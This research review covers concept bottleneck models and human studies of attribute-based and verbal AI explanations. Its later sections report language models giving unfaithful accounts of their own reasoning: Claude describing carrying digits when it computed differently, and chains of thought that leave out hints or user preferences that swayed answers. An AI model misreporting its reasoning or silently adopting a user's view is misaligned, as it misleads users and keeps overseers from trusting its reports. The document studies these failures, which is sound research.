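A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts named attributes and then decides from those attributes only. Unlike a heatmap or a set of similar pictures, it shows the named attributes behind its answer. For example, a birdwatcher can see that the model found a white throat but no striped chest, alongside the species it chose. If an attribute is wrong, she can correct it and the model decides again. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

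Premise 3 claims that a person and a machine need a shared description of the case. If so, a model that decides through named attributes should be a better partner than one that gives only a label. Several groups have tested this with laypeople and doctors.

### Attributes first, then the label

The animal classifier that Lampert and colleagues built in 2009 already worked through attributes, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a design that has two parts:

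y = f(g(x))

Here x is the photograph, g turns it into one score for each attribute, and f turns those scores into the label y. To build such a model, an engineer takes an ordinary network and resizes one of its layers to have one neuron per attribute, so each neuron in that layer has a name before training starts. The engineer also adds a training penalty for differences between those neurons' outputs and attribute labels that people have supplied.

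Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict attributes from photographs, while f separately learns to predict labels from the correct attributes. The two parts work together only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, by reducing the quantity

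error in the label + λ × (sum of the errors in the attributes)

The number λ sets how much the attributes matter in joint training. If λ is very large, joint training resembles sequential training. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and the neurons' names don't describe what they detect.

The first test used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. An ordinary network mislabelled 17.5% of the birds, while the bottleneck models mislabelled 19.9% when trained jointly, 24.3% sequentially and 24.0% independently. In the second test, the models graded knee X-rays for arthritis, with the bottleneck models using ten attributes such as bone spurs. All three bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. Radiologists use the same ten attributes when they assign the grade, which may be why the bottleneck did not hurt performance.

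Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network, using simple probes on its representation. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. This modestly supports Premise 1, since it suggests that ordinary training does not encode all of these attributes in an easily readable form.

Deciding through attributes can also make a model rely less on shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers cut birds out of their photographs and, for training, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the jointly trained bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background did not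 predict them well. But an error rate of 48% means the backgrounds probably still had a large effect.

### Correcting a missed striped chest

Suppose a model has to tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow. Its attribute scores run from −1 (certainly absent) to +1 (certainly present), and f combines three of them with invented weights:

score = 2 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 1.5 × warm-coloured chest

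A positive score means Savannah and a negative one means Le Conte's. The bird in the photograph is a Savannah sparrow, but its chest is in shadow, and g gives −0.6 for the striped chest, 0.5 for the white throat and −0.2 for the warm-coloured chest. The score is −1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.4, so the model misclassifies the bird as Le Conte's.

The birdwatcher can just make out the stripes and clicks "striped chest". This replaces −0.6 with +1, which raises the score to 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 and changes the answer to "Savannah". She didn't need to know either species, or why g had failed to detect the stripes. A heatmap would not have let her enter what she saw.

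Koh and colleagues estimated how much such corrections help by having a program replace predicted attributes with the correct ones. Correcting two of the ten knee attributes reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, the gain became large only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes. Independently trained models benefited most, because their second part had learned from correct attributes.

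These figures are for a partner who never misjudges an attribute. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but added that only careful studies with people could show this.

### What an attribute score can hide

One of the knee models was trained jointly, with a strong emphasis on getting the grade right. Replacing its predicted attributes with the correct ones made its answers slightly worse. The neuron labelled "bone spurs" had probably come to carry other information that helped predict the grade, which researchers call leakage, and the correction erased that information.

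A simple case shows how it works. Suppose two species are equally common and both have striped chests. Knowing that a bird's chest is striped then says nothing about which of the two it is. But if g gives the stripes a score of 0.80 for one species and 0.90 for the other, f can tell the species apart every time, while the screen shows "striped chest" for both. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses this as

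I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's score for an attribute, C is the true attribute and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true attribute gives 0 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about a different attribute, for instance if the score for stripes rises when the bird has a long tail.

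An early critique, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), used interpretability methods to trace attribute scores back to the input and concluded that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful there. These methods have their own faults, so this is not strong evidence on its own, but the result is unsurprising given how researchers usually label birds.

The bird collection's original attribute labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A sparrow photographed from behind can therefore be labelled as having a striped chest. The chest is not visible, but the detector can learn to recognise the species from the back and assign that species' attributes. An attribute accuracy of 97% may then partly measure how well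 the model recognises species, although the design is meant to infer species from attributes. The 2009 table of animal attributes had the same weakness, but the knee X-rays did not, because radiologists had assessed each one.

A third fault is that the list of attributes may be too short. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles from a list that omits scales. With 22 of the bird attributes, a strict bottleneck model identified just 47.6% of the birds. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel that carries information directly from the photograph to the label, but noted that the channel may carry the attribute the birdwatcher has just corrected.

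### The case for some leakage

Most of the literature treats leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nearly every real list of attributes is incomplete, so an accurate model has to get some of its information from outside the list. The question is then whether it can do so without making interventions less effective.

Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Divide the model's representation into a part for the named attributes and a remainder, R. The first condition is

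I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The remainder R must give someone who already knows the true attributes C about as much information about the label as the whole photograph X would. The second condition is that everything an attribute contributes to the label must be in the part that an intervention changes. Otherwise, the birdwatcher could correct "striped chest" while a copy of the error remained in R.

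Training for the second condition directly is hard, so Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a penalty for the errors that the model still makes after a program has set every attribute to its correct value. This trains f to use corrections and the remainder to supply what the attributes leave out. The second condition then tends to hold, perhaps because using the corrected attribute is simpler for a network than encoding it again elsewhere.

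One test used a model with 22 attribute scores and 500 unnamed numbers. With the new penalty, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. The two models detected the attributes almost equally well, and the penalized model also responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the penalty, the model shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

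This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that a person could follow the model's decisions, and no people took part. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed numbers presumably raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of attributes cannot fully explain its answers either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a strict model's label does follow from its attribute scores, even when there are too few to identify the bird. With the leaky model, a birdwatcher might agree with every attribute and still get a species that does not follow from them, and she could not tell whether the model had also relied on the shape of the bill or on the fence.

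Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a model may leak shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem of deep networks in general. That is true, but the bottleneck was attractive partly because it seemed to limit them.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports two studies. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, another 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow.

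The researchers chose the tasks because they differ. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but attributes such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion. Few people are familiar with the two sparrows, but nearly anyone can check for a striped chest. When two of the researchers labelled the attributes, they initially agreed on 90% of them for the birds and 74% for the emails.

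Each participant judged ten items and never learned whether an answer was right. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third also saw six attributes, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it had not. The fourth could click on those attributes to change them and see whether the label changed. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right about eight of every ten.

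They also avoided some of the usual faults. The bird detectors learned only from other species, so they could not recognise the two sparrows and infer their attributes from the species. Every test photograph showed all six attributes clearly. The results therefore come from a fairly well-made model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
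| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and attributes | 83 | 82 |
| Label and attributes that people could change | 83 | 83 |
| Model alone (set by the researchers) | 80 | 80 |

For emails, all three groups with help did significantly better than the group without it, but did not differ significantly from one another. The attributes made a clear difference only when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw attributes they could not change got 68% right, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Those who saw attributes had also read which ones point to fraud, and reading that list may itself have helped them spot it.

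For sparrows, both groups with attributes did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group did not. However, the attribute groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so the study does not establish whether attributes help more than labels alone.

This comparison is one of the most direct tests of Premise 3 because all the groups got advice from the same model, but only some also got a description of the case. The description added two to four percentage points. A real effect of that size could be too small to detect with fewer than 100 people in each group.

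The groups with attributes did a little better on average than either the model or unaided people, which is what complementarity requires. However, the reported tests compare groups of people only with one another, not with the model. The averages also suggest that advice made people less accurate when the model was wrong. On the sparrow photographs that the model got wrong, people without help got roughly 70% right, while the groups with help got between 50% and 60%. These differences were not significant.

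### Who used the interventions

When people could change attributes, they mostly changed the ones the model had wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong attributes and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But they left at least two-thirds of the errors unchanged, whereas the program in Koh's simulations corrected every attribute it was told to. This probably explains part of the gap between the simulated benefits and the real ones.

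People answered correctly about sparrows 88% of the time when they had changed at least one attribute and 79% of the time when they had changed none. For emails, accuracy was about the same with a change (82%) as without (83%).

About a third of the people who could change attributes never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, the sparrow group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group's 79% was just barely significant (p = 0.049). Leaving them out did not change the email results.

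The 86% is the most favourable figure in the paper and the least reliable. People who click on attributes are probably more careful than those who don't, and the label-only group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that careful people should then have stood out in the email study too. This is reasonable but not decisive, because care may help more when people can check an attribute by looking closely, such as whether a chest is striped. With everyone included, the comparison is 83% against 79%, and the difference was not significant.

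The sparrow study may understate the benefit of help because of the people it excluded. It lost 209 of its 551 recruits, 196 of them because they failed an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the group without help and only 9 were in the group that could change attributes, so the people who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive. The researchers also assigned the last 151 recruits to groups that needed more people, but got the same results from the first 400, whom they had assigned at random.

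Participants with any kind of help rated their trust in the model on eight statements, and overall ratings did not differ significantly between groups in either study. Those who had changed attributes gave a lower rating than the label-only group to one statement, that the system can do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails and 4 instead of 5 for sparrows, probably because seeing wrong attributes lowered their opinion of the model. But the model did outperform novices on these tasks, getting 80% right while unaided participants got 73% to 76%. The people who had examined the model most closely therefore had a slightly less accurate view of how good it was, even though some of them made better decisions with it.

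An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data fits this explanation. People who could see the attributes but not change them tended to reject a correct label more often as the number of wrong attributes increased, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the trend within each group was not. If the difference is real, wrong attributes do less harm when people can change them.

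The earlier experiments by Furby and colleagues, in which corrections increased people's agreement with a model more than they improved its answers, add a little evidence. According to Bogani and colleagues, laypeople played Blackjack in one experiment, with 13 in each group. There was some evidence that changing attributes helped, mostly when the model was not very accurate. But players had to use sliders for attributes that can only be true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten. A second experiment tested people with dermatology expertise on real skin images. It had no group that saw only the label or only fixed attributes, so nobody can separate the effect of the corrections from that of the advice.

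### Dermatologists' own terms

Doctors already share a technical vocabulary, so they should benefit more from attributes than people who are new to them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around this vocabulary. Fourteen dermatologists explained the known diagnoses of 3,611 skin images by choosing from a list of attributes, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and marking where they saw them. The system learned to detect these attributes. It diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, when it found at least two attributes that indicate melanoma, and a harmless mole otherwise. Using attributes did not reduce accuracy, which was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

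In the study's three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed images alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the attributes behind it. The system's diagnosis alone raised their accuracy significantly, from 66.2% to 72.3%. The table shows what the attributes added.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and attributes | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
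| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (average rating) | 7.5 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 | Yes |

The paper reports the last two effects as increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust. These figures sound larger than the change in the average ratings, probably because they are averages of the percentage change for each image, where a move from 1 to 2 on the scale counts as a 100% increase.

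The clinicians therefore became more confident and more trusting without becoming measurably more accurate. Chanda and colleagues welcome this because it may encourage doctors to use such systems. But it is neutral at best for the quality of decisions, and if the rise in agreement with wrong advice is real, it is a cause for concern. Familiarity may also explain some of the added confidence, because clinicians saw the attributes last, after they had already diagnosed the same images.

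Trust rose among the clinicians here, who could look at the attributes but not correct them. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, it fell slightly among the people who had changed attributes. A plausible list of reasons may reassure someone who only reads it, but a person whose job is to correct the list will look for mistakes.

The study also measured how much people's reasons overlapped with the system's. For each image, the overlap between two sets of attributes was twice the number they shared, divided by the total number in both sets. If a clinician and the system each name three attributes and share one, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.27 between clinicians and the system, and 0.28 between one clinician and another.

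The system's reasons thus overlapped with a dermatologist's about as much as another dermatologist's would, which is impressive, but the overlap was low in both cases. Premise 2 holds that people reason in attributes, and these clinicians could all choose attributes from the list, but experts who looked at the same lesion mostly chose different ones. A "shared description" may therefore be looser than the argument suggests, since dermatologists manage to work together with an overlap of 0.28.

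When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, greater overlap was weakly correlated with greater trust (0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The system's most common reason for diagnosing a mole was "melanoma simulator", a term for a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used the term for most moles, and many participants disagreed with it. An attribute model's explanations can therefore look like standard professional vocabulary when they reflect one expert's labelling habits.

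A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a more favourable result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, and their accuracy rose from 79.9% when they saw only the model's diagnosis to 82.7% when they also saw the attributes (p = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They again saw the attributes on their second look at each image, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. Taken at face value, the 2.8-point gain is similar to the gains of two to four points in the sparrow and email studies.

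### When people do not know the attributes

In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from the attributes. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when the attributes appeared, which suggests that attributes help only people who can check them.

In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people with hardly any relevant knowledge to judge whether 14 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Participants judged the lesions first alone and then with advice from a system that was correct on ten of them. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw which of eight attributes, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, had influenced the advice, in some cases with a sentence on what the attribute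 indicates. Two groups could also read analogies, for example that streaks are a sign of malignancy in the way a beak is a sign of a bird.

None of this made people more accurate. All five groups got between 62% and 65% right, so they would have done better to accept every answer from the system, which was 71% accurate. The explanations took extra time and significantly more mental effort. Of the participants who found them unhelpful, about 42% said they lacked the knowledge to interpret them.

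The plain sentences did change how people used the advice. When their first answer was wrong and the system was right, people switched 70% of the time if they had read what each attribute indicates, compared with 53% if they had seen only the advice and 49% if they had seen the attributes without the sentences. But when their first answer was right and the system was wrong, people who had read the sentences kept their answer only 35% of the time. The sentences seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. The analogies removed most of the benefit, perhaps because many people could not see how birds related to skin.

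The test was harder than real use would be. Medical names such as "irregular streaks" and "atypical pigment network" hint at the diagnosis, so He and colleagues replaced such adjectives with "type 1" and "type 2" to find out whether people could learn the attributes. Participants could consult example pictures. Still, naming the attributes a network uses does not make its decisions understandable to someone who does not know those attributes.

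### Concepts without names in a safety evaluation

Some explanation methods do not name their concepts. They show a set of picture fragments that affect the network in a similar way, and the user has to work out what the fragments have in common. This matters when people judge whether a system is safe, because they need to know whether it gives the right answer for the right reason.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to evaluate a system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. The system was simulated, and Müller chose the fragments by hand. Suppose the scene showed a person walking on the tracks. The five fragments that supposedly explained the decision could then be of five kinds, and participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 for each:

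- People walking on tracks, an exact match: 63
- People doing various things on tracks: 55
- People all standing on tracks, which is the wrong action: 57
- People walking in various places, on and off the tracks: 40
- People who only wore similar clothes: 32

Müller had expected a system that groups walking, standing and sitting on tracks to do as well as one that matches the exact action, since it may have learned the general idea of being on the tracks, which makes the scene dangerous. But participants rated it lower than the exact match and did not distinguish it from a system that consistently got the action wrong. They noticed when the fragments left out the tracks, so they understood what mattered for danger. But they missed, or did not value, the difference between a general concept and an error.

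An evaluator who reacts this way could mark down a system for generalising well. The participants were not railway experts, though, and they rated the system without using it to make a decision. They may also have assumed that its task was to find the most similar pictures. Müller suggests that adding a label such as "being on tracks" might help people recognise the general idea, which is the advantage named attributes are supposed to have.

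### How many attributes people can use

Bogani and colleagues used only six attributes to avoid overloading their participants. They cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which suggests that people may find models with many concepts impractical.

This limit conflicts with the need for a complete list. Six attributes were enough to separate two sparrows, but with 22, a strict model identified fewer than half of the photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes and still lost some accuracy. A birdwatcher in the field might meet any of those species and cannot check 112 attributes for each bird. If a model makes up for a short list with unnamed numbers, it decides partly on grounds she cannot see.

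Bogani and colleagues mention the option of selecting a few attributes for each case. For example, once a model has narrowed a bird down to two sparrow species, it could show only the attributes in which they differ. The birdwatcher would have much less to check, but she could no longer correct a mistake in the attributes that had ruled out the other species.

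## Whether a language model's own explanations close the gap

A birdwatcher who shows a photograph to a multimodal chatbot can ask why it called the bird a song sparrow, and it may reply that the streaks on the breast meet in a dark central spot. She does not have to check 112 attributes, because the chatbot picks out a few that matter for this bird. It also uses words she already knows and can answer further questions. If Premise 3 requires only a shared description of the case, the chatbot's explanation satisfies it.

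However, a concept bottleneck model must compute its output from the attributes it displays, while nothing in a chatbot's design ties its answer to the reasons it gives afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a language model produces these reasons in a separate computation that starts from the finished answer. That computation could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone, without using whatever led to the answer.

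*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore separates three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and useful if it helps people reach their goal, such as a more accurate decision. The remark about the dark spot would be plausible but unfaithful if the chatbot had relied on the fence. It might still be useful, because it would make the birdwatcher look at the breast.

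### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

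The researchers traced the actual calculation with a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*. They found Claude's neurons hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for its neuron layers whose 30 million features were easier to interpret. They drew a graph of the features that contributed to "95" and their effects on one another. To learn what an arithmetic feature detected, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

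The graph contained two paths that ran side by side:

- **Rough size:** a feature for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That one fed a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 fed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That one fed a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying a 1. The researchers found the same features when they traced the "95" in the conversation where Claude described carrying.

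A graph of the substitute model may not describe Claude accurately, so the researchers also changed features inside Claude itself. Claude uses the 6-and-9 feature elsewhere, including in a citation where it must work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. When they replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, although they tested it on a citation, not the original sum.

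Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false account to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while separately learning to add by whatever method worked. The same could happen with many other skills, but this example cannot show how often it does. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published their successes. The one-word format also left Claude no room to write out its steps. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may actually use those steps.

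Claude's account was also partly right, since it did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Carrying is a valid way to show that the answer is 95, so someone checking the sum can follow the explanation and would catch a wrong total. But the explanation is a poor guide for predicting Claude's mistakes, because a reader would expect trouble with carrying when the real weakness might be an imprecise estimate of the total.

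### Hints that models leave out

Tracing is slow, so most tests of faithfulness compare answers instead. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The tests usually examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

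*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known of these tests, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted the rate very poorly, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

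| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 |

The two hints with the lowest rates are the ones a human partner is most likely to give, by stating an opinion or reminding the model of its earlier answer.

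These percentages depend on the test and the scoring method as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and different criteria. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young's main judge, another language model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave a rate of 53.9% for the professor hint. A second procedure, which accepted almost any mention of the hint, gave 97.3%. Apparently the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as if his opinion had made no difference.

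Many users never read the chain of thought, so they miss information that appears only there. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Planted hints are artificial, and they may be becoming less useful as a test. Anthropic has said that its recent models follow them much less often, which leaves few changed answers to examine. Anthropic also reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This suggests that the model does what its reasoning proposes, but the reasoning could still omit something that influenced the model.

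Other studies have found omissions without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) counts it as a sign of unfaithfulness when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. It found such problems on ordinary questions, though less often in models trained to reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a program that changes one detail of a case at a time and checks whether the model's decision changes. Across seven models and three tasks, it found effects of gender, race and the formality of a person's writing that the models' reasoning did not mention.

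### Models that adopt the user's opinion

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of the user's own opinion, which matters especially to a team. The researchers gave 15 downloadable models questions with two sides, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of which side the user favoured. The evidence either stated the preference or left the model to infer it, and appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as emails.

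The answers took the user's side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the evidence of the user's preference came through a tool rather than a message, and when they had to infer that preference. The difference between message and tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Instructing the models to name the source of everything relevant did not reliably help, and for some models it increased the number of unrecorded influences from the user's own messages. Some answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, with no decision to record, so the rates probably overstate the omissions somewhat.

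Suppose a doctor's notes name a suspected diagnosis, and a model reads them before it examines the scan. The notes may sway the model to agree with her, even though its explanation cites only the scan. She would then mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. A second opinion is useful because independent readers tend to make different errors, but here the model would be more likely to repeat hers, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

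### Training models to explain themselves

*What Would Falsify It?* notes that when a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used the hint, or may have used it without mentioning it. The text alone doesn't show which happened. A user gets the same incomplete account either way, but the difference matters to an engineer who wants to fix it. If the information already reaches that computation, better training might be enough to get the model to report it.

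*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates such training. The hope is that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning it can report things an outside observer could not reliably infer from its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that trained models can explain their own internals better than other models can, but attributes this to architecture. A model already works in its own representations, while another model first has to learn to translate them. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

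There is little evidence yet on whether the training also covers the question a birdwatcher asks about a particular photograph. That would matter to her whether or not an accurate report counts as introspection.

### What users infer from an explanation

Even an incomplete explanation could help if people could tell from it when the model was likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared participants' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

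The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC as in the pneumonia study (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| | Model's own confidence | Confidence of people who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities therefore provided a useful warning of possible errors, but readers mostly didn't receive it. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Accuracy was only 50% to 63% because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people used to better performance would naturally guess too high. That cannot explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

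A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. But they did not help people recognise errors. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

The wording of that statement moved people's confidence in the right direction. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's real confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. In those judgements, people's confidence was more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer when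 they correctly suspected an error. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Decisions with and without verbal reasons

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured people's decisions directly. The 320 participants read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

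The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but much of the increase came on cases where the model was wrong. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback does not explain the result. A more likely explanation is that nobody can check the reasoning in such a task. A student with two absences and moderate family relationships might pass or fail, and a model can write a fluent argument for either result.

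Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the benefit depends heavily on the task. In one of their studies, 27 people had to infer the missing panel of a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a verbal or heatmap explanation. The explanation raised their confidence without making them more accurate.

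The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the advice was right on six. The table gives percentages.

| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
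| Answer and the model's reasons | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Showing people the model's reasons raised their accuracy by 24 points over showing the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from people following right advice more often, and the other 8 from correcting more of the model's mistakes. The group that saw the reasons was the only one to do better than the model's own 60%. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had 20 people, and the study cannot establish complementarity because no group worked unaided. It is still the most favourable result for verbal explanations among these trials, and the gain is far larger than the two to four points from named attributes.

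A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an argument against the question. A bad step can reveal a wrong answer, whether or not the model used those steps to reach it. Similarly, carrying digits can confirm a sum that Claude calculated in another way. But even on logic questions, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice.

### When people misreport their own reasons

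One could object that this holds machines to a standard people do not meet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Anthropic also says that even neuroscientists do not know every detail of how their own brains work. A birdwatcher might explain how she identified a sparrow by citing streaks she noticed only after recognising it, but her companions accept the explanation and the group still identifies its birds.

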